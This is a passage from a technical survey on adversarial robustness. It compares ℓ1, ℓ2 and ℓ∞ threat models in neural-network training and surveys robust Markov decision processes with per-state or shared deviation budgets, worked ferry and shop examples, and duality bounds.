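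Other researchers build the limit into the network. *Robust Design of Deep Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) uses Lyapunov theory, which proves stability with energy-like functions, to limit the layers' singular values so that the ℓ2 change at the final layer is at most a preset multiple of the attack's size. *Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons* (2021) addresses ℓ∞ attacks with units that compute the ℓ∞ distance between their input and a stored vector. By the triangle inequality, moving the input by ε changes this distance by at most ε, so stacked layers of these units cannot amplify an ℓ∞ attack.

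### Where the correspondence stops

An image has a fixed number of coordinates, so every ℓ2 ball fits inside a large enough ℓ∞ ball, and vice versa. For a 784-pixel image, an ℓ2 guarantee of radius 2.8 implies an ℓ∞ guarantee of radius 0.1. This conversion fails for signals of unlimited length, because a constant nonzero disturbance has a bounded peak but infinite energy.

The pixels also have no order in time. Shuffling the weights and the pixels of every image in the same way leaves all the norms and worst drops unchanged. By contrast, in a control system that does not change over time, each row of the matrix is a shifted copy of the same impulse response, and a disturbance cannot affect earlier outputs.

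The image attacker sees the whole image before choosing how to change it. In Lee and colleagues' control problem, random noise acts alongside the attacker, who knows the noise only up to the present step. This restriction doesn't weaken the attacker when there is no noise, because anyone who knows a linear system can compute the worst disturbance in advance. It matters when noise is present, because an attacker who could foresee the noise could start pushing the system in the same direction early.

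A classifier processes each picture once, so with a Lipschitz constant of 4, a change of 0.1 in the picture moves the output by at most 0.4. If the same network steers a machine, its output affects its next input. If the path through the machine has a peak gain of 0.3, the product of the two gains is 1.2. Because this exceeds 1, the small-gain theorem does not guarantee that the errors stay bounded.

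Wang and colleagues choose a range for the sensor readings, compute the range of commands the network can produce from it, and check that the readings stay within the original range under these commands and the worst peak-bounded attack. If they do, the range serves as an invariant set. This method avoids multiplying the gains and works even for networks whose output jumps. On a simulated cart that balances a pole, it gave a result five times better than the method that uses Lipschitz constants.

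## Neural networks trained against one norm and attacked in another

For a linear classifier, a short formula gives the worst change within a norm ball. No such formula exists for a deep network, so an attacker has to search for a damaging change and cannot be sure of having found the worst one. The usual method, projected gradient descent, repeatedly takes a small step that raises the network's loss (the error measure that training is meant to reduce) and, if the step leaves the ball, moves back to the nearest point inside it.

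Each gradient step has the same form as the best attack on a linear classifier, with the gradient in place of the weights. Under an ℓ1 bound, it therefore changes only one coordinate. This is very slow, so Tramèr and Boneh designed SLIDE, which changes a chosen fraction of the coordinates in each step.

Adversarial training runs such a search on each batch of pictures and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered pictures. Each search step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, so a ten-step search makes training take roughly ten times as much computation.

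Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly under attack. A weak attack makes this number too high, so many researchers use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, one of which uses no gradients. Union accuracy counts an image only if the network withstands the attacks in every norm considered, so it cannot exceed the lowest robust accuracy under any single norm.

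### The customary balls on CIFAR-10

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 coordinates between 0 and 1. The usual perturbation radii are 8/255 (about 0.031) for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1.

| Change | ℓ1 norm | ℓ2 norm | ℓ∞ norm | Balls that contain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All coordinates by 8/255 | 96.4 | 1.74 | 0.031 | ℓ∞ |
| All coordinates by 2/255 | 24.1 | 0.43 | 0.008 | ℓ∞, ℓ2 |
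| One coordinate by 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | ℓ2, ℓ1 |
| Twelve coordinates by 1 | 12 | 3.46 | 1 | ℓ1 |

None of the balls contains another. The corners of the ℓ∞ ball, where every coordinate moves by the full 8/255, have an ℓ2 norm of 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit. The ℓ2 ball lets a single coordinate move by 0.5, about sixteen times the ℓ∞ limit.

In d dimensions, the largest ℓ2 ball inside an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε also has radius ε, while the smallest ℓ2 ball containing it has radius √d·ε. An ℓ∞ guarantee of 8/255 therefore implies an ℓ2 guarantee of only 0.031. The factor √d is 55 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for a 224 × 224 colour image. The peak gain of a linear control system with n states is at most 2n + 1 times its energy gain, however long the signal lasts, but the factor for images grows with resolution.

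For a network without adversarial training, the choice of norm matters surprisingly little. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, attacked ordinary networks with an ℓ1 budget and then capped the change in any single coordinate as well. The budget was 4 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In six of the twelve combinations of data, network and attack, a cap of 8/255 or less preserved at least 95 per cent of the attack's success. These capped attacks fooled the networks on 87 to 98 per cent of the pictures they had classified correctly.

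A change that satisfies both limits has an ℓ2 norm of at most √(4 × 8/255), or 0.35, so it lies inside all three usual balls. An ordinary network therefore fails even where the balls overlap. The differences between the norms appear after adversarial training, which removes weaknesses in one ball but can leave them in the others.

### One network against several attacks

Tramèr and Boneh used an example with one strong feature and many weak ones to prove that, on some data, a classifier cannot be robust in both ℓ1 and ℓ∞. They then tested for the same conflict in real images. They trained one network against each norm separately and two more against all the norms together. Of those two, one trained on the most damaging attack on each image ("max") and the other on all the attacks ("avg").

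The first data set was MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with perturbation radii of 0.3 for ℓ∞, 2 for ℓ2 and 10 for ℓ1. The table gives accuracies in per cent, using the worst result over several attacks in each norm.

| Trained against | No attack | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.4 | 0.0 | 8.5 | 12.4 | 0.0 |
| ℓ∞ | 99.1 | 91.1 | 11.3 | 12.1 | 6.8 |
| ℓ2 | 98.5 | 0.4 | 71.8 | 68.0 | 0.4 |
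| ℓ1 | 98.9 | 0.0 | 50.6 | 78.5 | 0.0 |
| All three, "avg" | 97.3 | 76.7 | 58.3 | 53.9 | 49.9 |
| All three, "max" | 97.2 | 71.7 | 56.0 | 62.6 | 52.4 |

Without a trade-off, one network could match every specialist and reach a union accuracy of up to 71.8 per cent. The better of the two joint networks fell almost 20 points short of that.

Misleading gradients explain part of the shortfall. The ℓ∞ specialist had learned first-layer filters that output zero until a pixel rises above 0.3, the radius of the attack. Most MNIST pixels belong to the black background, so an ℓ∞ attack can rarely activate these filters. An ℓ2 or ℓ1 attack can raise a few pixels past 0.3, but the filters have zero gradient below that threshold, so a gradient search gets no information from them about which pixels to change. Under such a search in the ℓ2 norm, the ℓ∞ specialist appeared to score 78.1 per cent, more than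 the 74.7 per cent of the network trained on ℓ2 attacks. An attack that uses only the network's decisions cut its score to 14.0 per cent.

The joint networks learned the same kind of filter. No single gradient attack brought the "max" network below 70 per cent, and only the gradient-free attacks showed how weak it was. Training had rewarded the network for making damaging changes harder for the search to find, as well as for resisting them. The figure of 52.4 per cent therefore reflects a flaw in the training attack as well as any real conflict between the norms, and the experiment does not separate the two. Tramèr and Boneh suggested training on gradient-free attacks or extending methods that prove robustness, but gradient-free attacks take a lot of computation and the proof methods give much weaker guarantees.

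On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh used smaller radii than usual, 4/255 for ℓ∞ and 2000/255 (about 7.8) for ℓ1. The network trained only against ℓ∞ attacks scored 71.0 per cent on ℓ∞ and 16.4 on ℓ1. The network trained only against ℓ1 attacks scored 66.2 on ℓ1 and 53.4 on ℓ∞. The "max" network scored 65.7 on ℓ∞, 62.5 on ℓ1 and 61.1 on the union, about five points below the 66.2 that would be possible without a trade-off. Its union accuracy is close to its separate scores, so most of the pictures it misclassified under one attack were also misclassified under the other. Both joint networks reached 100 per cent accuracy on the training pictures, and Tramèr and Boneh suspected that the networks had memorised pictures because they could not learn features that resist both attacks.

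### Why training on two norms covers a third

An attacker can also mix norms, using part of the ℓ1 budget and the remaining share of the ℓ∞ budget on the same picture. Against a linear classifier, this does no better than the stronger of the two attacks alone. If the full ℓ1 attack lowers the score by 3 and the full ℓ∞ attack lowers it by 2, half of each lowers it by 2.5. On CIFAR-10, mixing lowered the accuracy of Tramèr and Boneh's "max" network only from 61.1 to 58.0 per cent, so the network behaved almost like a linear classifier.

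All these mixtures form the convex hull of the two balls, the smallest convex set that contains both. A linear classifier that withstands the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ balls therefore withstands the whole hull, including the ℓ2 ball of radius 0.61 from the linear analysis. Croce and Hein conjectured that this would hold approximately for networks, because many common networks are piecewise linear. Since 0.61 exceeds the customary ℓ2 radius of 0.5, they left ℓ2 attacks out of training and used either an ℓ1 or an ℓ∞ attack on each batch. When they adapted an existing robust network in this way, they chose the norm with the higher current error more often.

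They compared this method with its rivals on a ResNet-18, a common network of moderate size, at the customary radii.

| Trained against | No attack | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 84.0 | 48.1 | 59.7 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| ℓ2 | 88.9 | 27.3 | 68.7 | 25.3 | 20.9 |
| ℓ1 | 85.9 | 22.1 | 64.9 | 59.5 | 22.1 |
| Worst of all three | 80.4 | 45.7 | 66.0 | 48.6 | 44.0 |
| ℓ1 and ℓ∞ only | 81.9 | 43.0 | 66.4 | 53.0 | 42.4 |

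The network in the last row was not trained on ℓ2 attacks, yet it came within about two points of the network trained only on ℓ2 attacks and scored slightly higher than the one trained on all three norms. The method is also faster. When Croce and Hein adapted an existing ℓ∞-robust network, one pass through the data took 160 seconds, compared with 466 seconds for training on the worst of all three attacks.

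Croce and Hein tested whether the hull was responsible by varying the two radii while keeping their product fixed. This keeps the largest ℓ2 ball inside the hull nearly the same size, while the radius of the largest ℓ2 ball inside the union ranges from 0.13 to 0.44. The resulting networks were about equally robust to ℓ2 attacks of any given size, as expected if the hull determines ℓ2 robustness.

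By the same reasoning, the method should fail when the omitted norm's ball extends outside the hull. Jiang and Singh (2024), in *RAMP*, tested this with an ℓ2 radius of 1.5, which makes the ball far too large to fit inside the hull. The network trained only on ℓ1 and ℓ∞ scored 25.5 per cent on ℓ2, compared with 35.7 for one trained on the worst of all three attacks. A designer can therefore leave out a norm if its ball fits inside the hull of the others, but should otherwise include it.

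### Whether the trade-off has narrowed

The highest scores come from fine-tuning, a short second round of training on a network that is already robust in one norm. Croce and Hein took a very large network that had been trained with extra images to resist ℓ∞ attacks, and trained it against both ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks for three more passes through the data. Its ℓ1 accuracy rose from 8.1 to 58.3 per cent, its ℓ∞ accuracy fell from 65.6 to 54.3 per cent, and its union accuracy rose from 8.1 to 51.2 per cent.

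Jiang and Singh tried to preserve more of the original robustness. Their method, RAMP, takes the images on which the network withstands an ℓ∞ attack and trains the network to give outputs under an ℓ1 attack that are closer to its outputs under the ℓ∞ attack. For the same large network, they reported accuracies of 54.7 per cent on ℓ∞, 74.6 on ℓ2, 57.9 on ℓ1 and 53.3 on the union. Jiang and Singh measured a union accuracy of 51.6 per cent for Croce and Hein's method.

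Specialists derived from this network do far better in their own norms. The network itself scored 65.6 per cent on ℓ∞ before the second round of training, and Croce and Hein's fine-tuned versions reached 80.0 on ℓ2 and 70.2 on ℓ1. Union accuracy across all three norms is still about 12 points below the ℓ∞ specialist's score. The gap is smaller for the ResNet-18, where RAMP reached a union accuracy of 44.6, against 48.1 for the specialist in its own norm.

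On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, a one-pass version of RAMP brought a vision transformer to a union accuracy of 29.1 per cent. A vision transformer is a network that cuts a picture into patches and relates them to one another. Jiang and Singh measured 23.4 per cent for Croce and Hein's method on the same model, but Croce and Hein had reported 26.7 per cent, so part of the apparent gain may come from differences in the set-up.

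Two methods from 2026 improve union accuracy slightly. *S2O* (2026) adds a penalty on correlated weights to RAMP, and its union accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 0.8 points higher than RAMP's with an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 and 0.4 points higher with an ℓ2 radius of 1.5. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) uses several expert networks and selects which ones to activate based on the image. Its union accuracy was 18.2 per cent on CIFAR-100 and 39.7 per cent on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, each a little over two points above the better of two earlier methods.

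*When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into new weights. The networks were trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 at the usual radii, and the best union accuracy was 40.6 per cent. The table shows the paper's results with stochastic gradient descent, the standard optimiser. WRN-34-10 is a convolutional network, which scans the picture with small filters, and ViT-B and ViT-L are vision transformers.

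| Network | Trained against | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | ℓ∞ | 44.1 | 57.7 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| WRN-34-10 | ℓ1 and ℓ∞ | 38.2 | 63.3 | 50.5 | 37.7 |
| ViT-B | ℓ∞ | 31.0 | 50.4 | 32.6 | 28.1 |
| ViT-B | ℓ1 and ℓ∞ | 29.6 | 52.7 | 44.8 | 29.6 |
| ViT-L | ℓ∞ | 34.3 | 55.3 | 35.0 | 30.3 |
| ViT-L | ℓ1 and ℓ∞ | 32.5 | 55.9 | 47.4 | 32.5 |

The transformers kept much of their ℓ1 robustness after training on ℓ∞ attacks alone, and adding ℓ1 attacks to the training lowered their ℓ∞ robustness by less than two points, though they also started with less of it. This pattern does not seem to hold in general, since two ImageNet transformers that Croce and Hein examined scored only about 3 per cent against ℓ1 attacks after ℓ∞ training.

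Robustness in one norm can also fall sharply late in training while robustness in another hardly changes. Yan and colleagues used the optimiser Muon to train a larger convolutional network against both ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks. Between the best intermediate version and the last one, its ℓ1 accuracy fell from 47.7 to 11.1 per cent, but its ℓ∞ accuracy fell only from 40.0 to 37.9 per cent, so a developer tracking ℓ∞ accuracy alone would have missed the larger drop.

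Other recent measurements agree. *Auto-ART* (2026) examined ten networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, and found that accuracy averaged 23.5 points lower in the worst norm than in ℓ∞. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) fine-tuned an ℓ∞-robust CIFAR-10 network on one type of attack after another, tested it against every type each time, and found that the losses in robustness outweighed the gains.

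The trade-off has narrowed only slightly. On the same large network, union accuracy rose by 1.7 points between the methods of 2022 and 2024, and the 2026 methods improve on their own baselines by 0.4 to 2.4 points. None of these 2026 papers reports a union accuracy above 53.3 per cent for CIFAR-10 at the usual radii, although Yan and colleagues used smaller networks and no extra images. A convolutional network trained only on ℓ∞ still has almost no robustness to ℓ1 attacks.

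### Is a norm ball a threat model?

Better scores on all three balls would not establish that the balls cover the disturbances that matter. Many changes that people barely notice are very large in every norm. For example, shifting a picture of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, sideways by one pixel changes every coordinate by 1. The ℓ2 distance is 55, over a hundred times the customary radius, but a person sees the same stripes.

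Tramèr and Boneh tested shifts of up to three pixels and rotations of up to 30 degrees on CIFAR-10. Their network trained only against ℓ∞ noise was 71.0 per cent accurate under that noise, but it withstood both the noise and the spatial changes on only 8.7 per cent of the pictures. Training on both raised this to 65.7 per cent. When the attacker combined a smaller rotation with weaker noise, accuracy fell to 56.0 per cent. Tramèr and Boneh prove that, in their model, such a combination can be more effective than either attack alone even against a linear classifier, so the argument about mixtures does not apply here.

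They also prove that the two kinds of robustness can conflict. In a version of their example where the features lie on a grid, a shift can hide the strong feature among the weak ones. A classifier that relies on the strong feature fails under shifts, while one that ignores it fails under ℓ∞ noise. As the number of positions the strong feature can be shifted to grows, the lower bound on any classifier's error rate, averaged over the two attacks, approaches one half.

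Two changes of equal norm can also look different. Shirian and colleagues found that some of their capped attacks on ImageNet produced pictures closer to the originals than the uncapped attacks did, by two learned measures of visual similarity. They did not test this with human viewers.

Real attackers are not bound by a norm either, and may put a sticker on an object or exploit fog and snow. Croce and Hein tried eight attacks outside the norm balls: changes to a few pixels, patches, frames, artificial fog and snow, striped noise, elastic warping and changes based on JPEG compression. An ordinary network classified none of the pictures correctly under all eight attacks, and an ℓ∞-trained one did so for 2.0 per cent. Their network trained on ℓ1 and ℓ∞ reached 15.9 per cent, about twice as much as one trained with a learned measure of visual similarity. Training on several balls therefore helps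 somewhat against attacks outside them, but at least one attack still fooled even the best network on most pictures.

Defenders of norm balls can reply that a ball is a necessary test, even if it is not a complete threat model. If every picture in the ball clearly shows the same object, a classifier that changes its answer there has made a mistake, whatever attackers do outside it. A ball also has an exact definition, so different laboratories can run the same test and sometimes prove a result.

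This reply is sound only if the radius is small enough. On MNIST, an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5 would let the attacker turn every picture into the same uniform grey, so no classifier could pass. Even with a suitable radius, although failure inside the ball establishes a defect, success is little evidence of robustness to other changes. The ResNet-18 that scores 48.1 per cent on ℓ∞, for example, scores 6.3 per cent on ℓ1. Calling a network "robust" without naming the norm and the radius is therefore misleading.

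The mismatch is sharper for language models. A language model turns each token, a word or part of a word, into a list of numbers called a vector. A developer can train the model against small changes to these vectors, or to later internal ones, that stay within a ball defined by a norm. Gradients make such changes easy to find. But a user can only replace, insert or delete tokens, and replacing a token changes its vector to that of another token. A ball too small to reach another token's vector contains no other text, while one large enough to reach it also contains many vectors that no text produces. Inserting a sentence changes the number of vectors, so the norm can't measure the size of that change. Training inside the ball may still help against hostile text if both kinds of attack exploit the same internal weakness, but testing whether it does requires attacks written as text.

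## Decision processes with a per-state bound or a shared budget

In a sequence of decisions, each outcome sets the starting point for the next decision, whereas a classifier's mistake on one picture has no effect on the next picture. The usual model of sequential decisions is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the process is in one of several states, and the decision maker picks an action and receives a reward. The next state is random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for picking actions, and the aim is a high expected total reward. If the process never ends, a discount factor below 1 shrinks later rewards so that their sum stays finite.

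With known probabilities, one can find the best policy by working backwards from the last step. Let V_t(s) be the best expected reward from step t onwards in state s. Then

V_t(s) = max over actions a of [r(s,a) + Σ p(s'|s,a)·V_{t+1}(s')],

where r is the reward and the sum runs over all possible next states s'.

But the probabilities usually come from limited data. In a robust MDP, the designer specifies a set of possible probabilities, called the uncertainty set, and looks for the policy that does best under the worst member of that set. Researchers imagine that an opponent, called "nature", picks this worst member.

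### Independent choices at every state

An uncertainty set is rectangular if the transition probabilities at each state can vary independently of those at other states. Such a set corresponds to the peak bound in control because the limit applies to each state separately, so a full-size deviation at one state does not reduce the deviation allowed at the next.

This independence keeps the backward calculation intact. If nature can also choose separately for each action, the only change is an extra minimum:

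V_t(s) = max over a, min over p in the set for (s,a), of [r(s,a) + Σ p(s')·V_{t+1}(s')].

*Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a set of textbook notes by Grand-Clément (2026), explains this from nature's side. Once the policy is fixed, nature faces its own MDP, in which it acts by choosing the probabilities. One fixed worst choice per state is therefore enough against a policy that depends only on the current state. Without rectangularity, finding the worst case for even a single policy can be NP-hard, meaning no known method solves all large instances in reasonable time.

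Because a rectangular set bounds each state independently, it can include impossible combinations. For example, a tidal stream might make a ferry's outward crossing more likely to fail and its return crossing more likely to succeed. A rectangular set would also include the case where the tide runs against the ferry in both directions.

### At most D deviations

*Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (Mannor, Mebel and Xu, 2012) keeps the separate set for each state and adds a shared limit. Every state has nominal parameters, the designer's best estimates, and the actual parameters may deviate from them at most D times. If D = 0, the problem is an ordinary MDP. If D equals the number of steps, the limit has no effect and the set is rectangular again.

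Their main algorithm assumes that nature decides at each step, after seeing the action, and that the decision maker then learns whether a deviation occurred. It adds the number of remaining deviations, d, to the state. Writing p⁰ and r⁰ for the nominal values and U_s for nature's options at state s, the recursion for d ≥ 1 is

V_t(s,d) = max over a of the smaller of

- r⁰(s,a) + Σ p⁰(s'|s,a)·V_{t+1}(s',d), if nature leaves the parameters alone, and
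- the minimum over (p,r) in U_s of r(s,a) + Σ p(s'|s,a)·V_{t+1}(s',d−1), if it uses a deviation.

When d = 0, only the first option remains. The running time is proportional to T·D·|S|·|A|·(|S| + M), where T is the number of steps, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and M is the work for one minimisation over U_s. The budget multiplies the running time by about D.

Suppose a ferry company chooses each day between the open sea, which earns 3 if the crossing succeeds and loses 5 if it fails, and a sheltered route that always earns 1. Nominally the open crossing always succeeds, but nature may lower its probability of success to any value down to 0. Compared with a successful open crossing, a failed one costs the company 8 and a day on the sheltered route costs it 2. With n days left and d deviations remaining, the recursion gives a worst-case total of 3n minus the smaller of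 2n and 8d.

| Deviations allowed in 10 days | Worst-case total | Route on the first day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | open sea |
| 1 | 22 | open sea |
| 2 | 14 | open sea |
| 3 to 10 | 10 | sheltered |

The company takes the open sea as long as more than four days are left for each remaining deviation. If a feared storm has not come by the last few days, it switches to the sheltered route, because too few days remain to earn back the loss from a storm. A policy based only on the weather model, and not on the remaining budget, could not make this switch.

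The company can count deviations because a failed crossing reveals one. But in general, as Grand-Clément points out, a decision maker who sees only the states cannot tell which probabilities produced them. Mannor and colleagues have in mind applications where an outside signal, such as a storm or a market crash, marks the deviation, or where the deviation produces outcomes that would be very rare under the nominal model.

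A finite D also has the same limitation as a finite energy budget, since the deviations must eventually stop over an unlimited horizon. Mannor and colleagues also treat a discounted count, in which later deviations use less of the budget, so nature can deviate forever if the budget is large enough.

### When nature commits in advance

In a second version of the model, nature picks at most D states before the process starts, and their parameters keep the deviating values throughout. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability, and a deviation in either state adds 10 to the loss. With D = 1, the expected loss from deviation is 5 if nature must pick the state in advance, and 10 if it can pick after the state is reached.

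Committing can help nature, because a committed deviation affects every visit to its state. In the ferry example, every day starts in the same state, so a single committed deviation makes all the open crossings fail. The committed version suits a wrong estimate or a broken machine, and the step-by-step version suits a passing event.

Mannor and colleagues prove that the committed version is NP-hard, even when nature's options at each state form a line segment between two points. If only rewards can deviate, they can find the best policy in polynomial time. This case is easier because, under a fixed policy, changing a reward does not affect how often the process visits each state. The damage at a state is the expected number of visits times the drop in reward, and nature picks the D states where this product is largest. Changing a transition probability also alters the visits to other states,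 so the total damage from several deviations is no longer the sum of their separate effects, and nature may have to compare a huge number of combinations.

That positive result depends on letting the policy randomise. Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke (2024), in *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty*, give an example with two actions, each leading to its own reward of 1, where nature may cut one reward to 0. A deterministic policy gets nothing, because nature cuts the reward for the action it chooses. Choosing each action with probability 1/2 gives an expected reward of 1/2.

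Deterministic policies are still attractive in practice. A hospital may be unwilling to choose treatments at random, and safety certification of a self-driving car may require behaviour that engineers can reproduce. Wu and colleagues show that this restriction makes the problem much harder:

- With two stages and a single reward that may deviate, finding the best deterministic policy is already NP-hard. A polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee slightly less than a fifth of the best worst-case reward.
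- With more stages and deviations, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the optimum, unless P = NP.
- With uncertain transition probabilities, it is NP-hard to decide whether any deterministic policy guarantees more than zero, even if only two state-action pairs can deviate. Under standard assumptions, the general problem cannot even be written as an integer program of reasonable size.

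The problem is no longer hard in the step-by-step version, where nature moves after seeing the action. Randomising then has no benefit, and the backward recursion finds a deterministic optimal policy.

### Choosing D

If deviations occur independently and their expected number is m, the actual number exceeds

m + (L/3)·(1 + √(1 + 18m/L)), where L = ln(1/δ),

with probability at most δ. Mannor and colleagues give this bound to justify limiting the number of deviations, and a designer can also use it to choose D. For 100 days with a 5 per cent chance of a deviation each day, m is 5. With δ = 0.01, the formula gives 13.5, so D = 13 is enough. The bound is somewhat cautious, since an exact binomial calculation gives 11.

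With D = 13, the ferry company takes the open sea and is sure of at least 196 over the 100 days, provided that no more than 13 crossings fail. The rectangular set guarantees only 100, but that guarantee holds in any weather. The argument for the larger figure assumes that storms occur independently, which is doubtful because they tend to come in clusters.

Mannor and colleagues tested the method on a simulated shop that can store 20 items and runs for 100 days. An item costs 5 and sells for 50, and an average of 10 customers come each day. Holding n items costs 2n² a day, and turning away n customers costs 7n². On a "rush" day, 20 customers come.

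Too much caution is expensive in this example. Ignoring the cost of buying stock, a shop that opens with 20 items makes 200 on a rush day, while one that opens with 10 loses 400. On an ordinary day, with exactly ten customers, the shop with 20 items loses 300 and the shop with 10 makes 300. Stocking 20 items instead of 10 therefore gains 600 on a rush day and loses 600 on an ordinary day, so it pays off only if rushes are at least about as common as ordinary days.

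The simulation covered three rush probabilities, with 100,000 runs. When D was close to the expected number of rushes, the policy earned about as much as the best policy for a shopkeeper who knows the rush probability. The policy did worse with D = 0 and with D = 100. The simulation measured average earnings when rushes are independent and did not test the worst case that the policy was designed for. The shopkeeper can count rushes fairly reliably, because only about one ordinary day in 290 brings 20 or more customers.

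### Counts, totals and energies

The shared budget D limits the number of deviations regardless of their size, so a tiny change to the probabilities uses as much of it as the worst possible change. An energy budget would instead limit the sum of the squared sizes. Mannor and colleagues also propose a fractional version for parameters that are often slightly wrong and rarely very wrong. In this version, a deviation that goes a fraction α of the way from the nominal value to the edge of the set uses α units of the budget. The budget then limits the sum of the sizes, as an ℓ1 norm does, with a separate limit of 1 at each step.

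For the ferry, let α be the probability that nature makes an open-sea crossing fail, so the expected loss for the day is 8α. The table shows the losses nature can cause over 100 days if the company always takes the open sea.

| Limit on nature | A worst plan | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| At most one deviation | one certain failure | 8 |
| Values of α sum to at most 1 | 1 per cent every day | 8 |
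| Squares of α sum to at most 1 | 10 per cent every day | 80 |
| Each α at most 1 | certain failure every day | 800 |

Because of the squaring, small deviations use little of an energy budget, so an opponent gains by spreading the disturbance over many days. Under the last limit, the company would use the sheltered route and lose only 200.

The fractional budget combines a total with a limit at each step. The per-step limit has no effect when the total is at most 1, and it is the only limit that matters when the total is 100, which makes the set rectangular. Wu and colleagues trace the idea of a budgeted set to work by Bertsimas and Sim in robust optimisation. Attackers that learn when to use such a budget face the same kind of constraint.

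### A price instead of a budget

Adding the remaining budget to the state is easy for a count, which takes only D + 1 values. Remaining energy can take any value, so a computer has to round it to a grid, and the controller has to know how much energy the disturbance has already used. H∞ control avoids both difficulties by charging nature a price λ for each unit of squared disturbance. For a state x, a command u, a disturbance w and an output y to be kept small, the designer solves

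V_t(x) = min over u, max over w, of [|y_t|² − λ|w_t|² + V_{t+1}(x_{t+1})].

The total penalty is the sum of the penalties at each step, so the recursion doesn't need to track how much of the budget has been used. The H∞ calculation for the tank handles the disturbance the same way, with λ = γ².

The priced game also gives a bound for the problem with a fixed energy budget E. The argument, known as weak duality, takes three steps:

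1. Take any policy, any price λ ≥ 0 and any disturbance with energy at most E. Since λ·(E − energy) is not negative, the loss is at most λE + (loss − λ·energy).
2. The part in brackets is at most what nature can gain in the priced game, where it has no budget.
3. Choose the policy that makes this gain smallest. Its worst loss under the budget is then at most λE plus the value of the priced game.

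Every nonnegative λ gives a valid bound, and the designer can search for the λ that gives the lowest one. In the ferry example with E = 1, nature's net gain from an open crossing is 8α − λα². At λ = 40, this gain is largest at α = 0.1, where it is 0.4 a day, or 40 over 100 days. Adding λE = 40 gives a bound of 80, which equals the worst loss under the energy budget. At λ = 20, the bound is 100, which is valid but loose.

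The bound can exceed the true worst-case loss. Suppose a ship has two engines, and the company loses 10 only if both fail. If only one engine can fail, the loss is zero, but a penalty of 5 per failed engine gives a bound of 5, and no other penalty gives a lower one. The gap arises because the entire loss comes from the second failure.

For a fixed policy, the largest possible loss is a function of the budget. Replacing the budget limit with a linear penalty gives an upper bound on this loss, and the lowest such bound is the smallest concave function that is nowhere below the loss function. The bound is therefore exact at any budget where the two functions meet. Diminishing returns to a larger budget are enough to ensure this. Optimising over policies adds no gap if the bound is exact for the policy that is best under the fixed budget, because the minimisations over policies and penalty rates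 can be done in either order.

For a linear system under linear control, with squared output as the loss, the bound is exact. If the system starts at rest, the largest output energy is γ²E, where γ is the energy gain and E is the disturbance's energy budget, and the best multiplier on disturbance energy is γ². The bound is still exact from other starting points, by the S-lemma, a theorem about pairs of quadratic functions, but the best multiplier changes. Suppose the tank without a pump starts 10 above normal and the disturbance has an energy of at most 1. A multiplier of γ² = 100 bounds the sum of squared levels by 1,100, while a multiplier of about 167 lowers the bound to 799. The fixed-budget controller of Mannini and Rawlings searches for the best multiplier by solving a small optimisation problem at each step.

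Grand-Clément describes a similar pair of problems for MDPs that measure nature's deviation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are equal and grows as they differ more. One problem limits the total divergence over the whole run, and the other penalizes nature for each unit of divergence. The best penalty rate again gives exactly the value of the problem with the limit. For a single coin toss that pays 10 for heads and nothing for tails, a limit of 0.1 lets nature lower the chance of heads from 50 to about 28 per cent, so the worst expected payment is 2.8. A penalty of about 10.6 per unit of divergence gives the same value. If the designer instead applies the limit separately at every step, the set becomes rectangular.

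Deep reinforcement learning uses similar penalties, or ratios of loss to disturbance size, where the exact game is too large to solve.

### How much the volume of a cube proves

Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular $L_p$ Robust Markov Decision Processes*, argue that rectangular sets are far too cautious. They instead place a single norm limit on the errors in all the transition probabilities together. With the ℓ2 norm the set is a ball, and the smallest rectangular set around it resembles a cube. A ball fills 79 per cent of its cube in two dimensions but only 0.25 per cent in ten. Most of the cube's volume lies near its corners, where many errors are large at once, which Kumar and colleagues consider very unlikely.

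This has some merit when the errors are independent, for example because each state's probabilities come from separate data. But a set's volume alone does not determine how cautious it is. For 100 independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, a ball of radius 11.65 contains all of them with 99 per cent probability, and so does a cube that allows each error to reach 3.89. Suppose the loss is the sum of the errors that matter.

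| Errors that matter | Worst loss in the ball | Worst loss in the cube | Loss exceeded with 1 per cent probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 116.5 | 389 | 23.3 |
| One | 11.65 | 3.89 | 2.33 |

The cube is more than three times as pessimistic as the ball when all the errors matter, but the ball is three times as pessimistic as the cube when only one does. Even the ball's worst-case loss for 100 errors is five times the loss a statistician would plan for. Comparing the two by volume is also unfair to the cube, because the smallest cube around this ball allows each error to reach 11.65, and a designer who knew the errors were independent would have no reason to choose that cube.

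The argument fails against an adversary, because one who can disturb every state at full strength will choose the worst corner, however little of the volume lies near it. In that case the ball leaves out attacks that can happen. If the adversary has to share a limited resource between states, a ball or a budget may describe the threat well.

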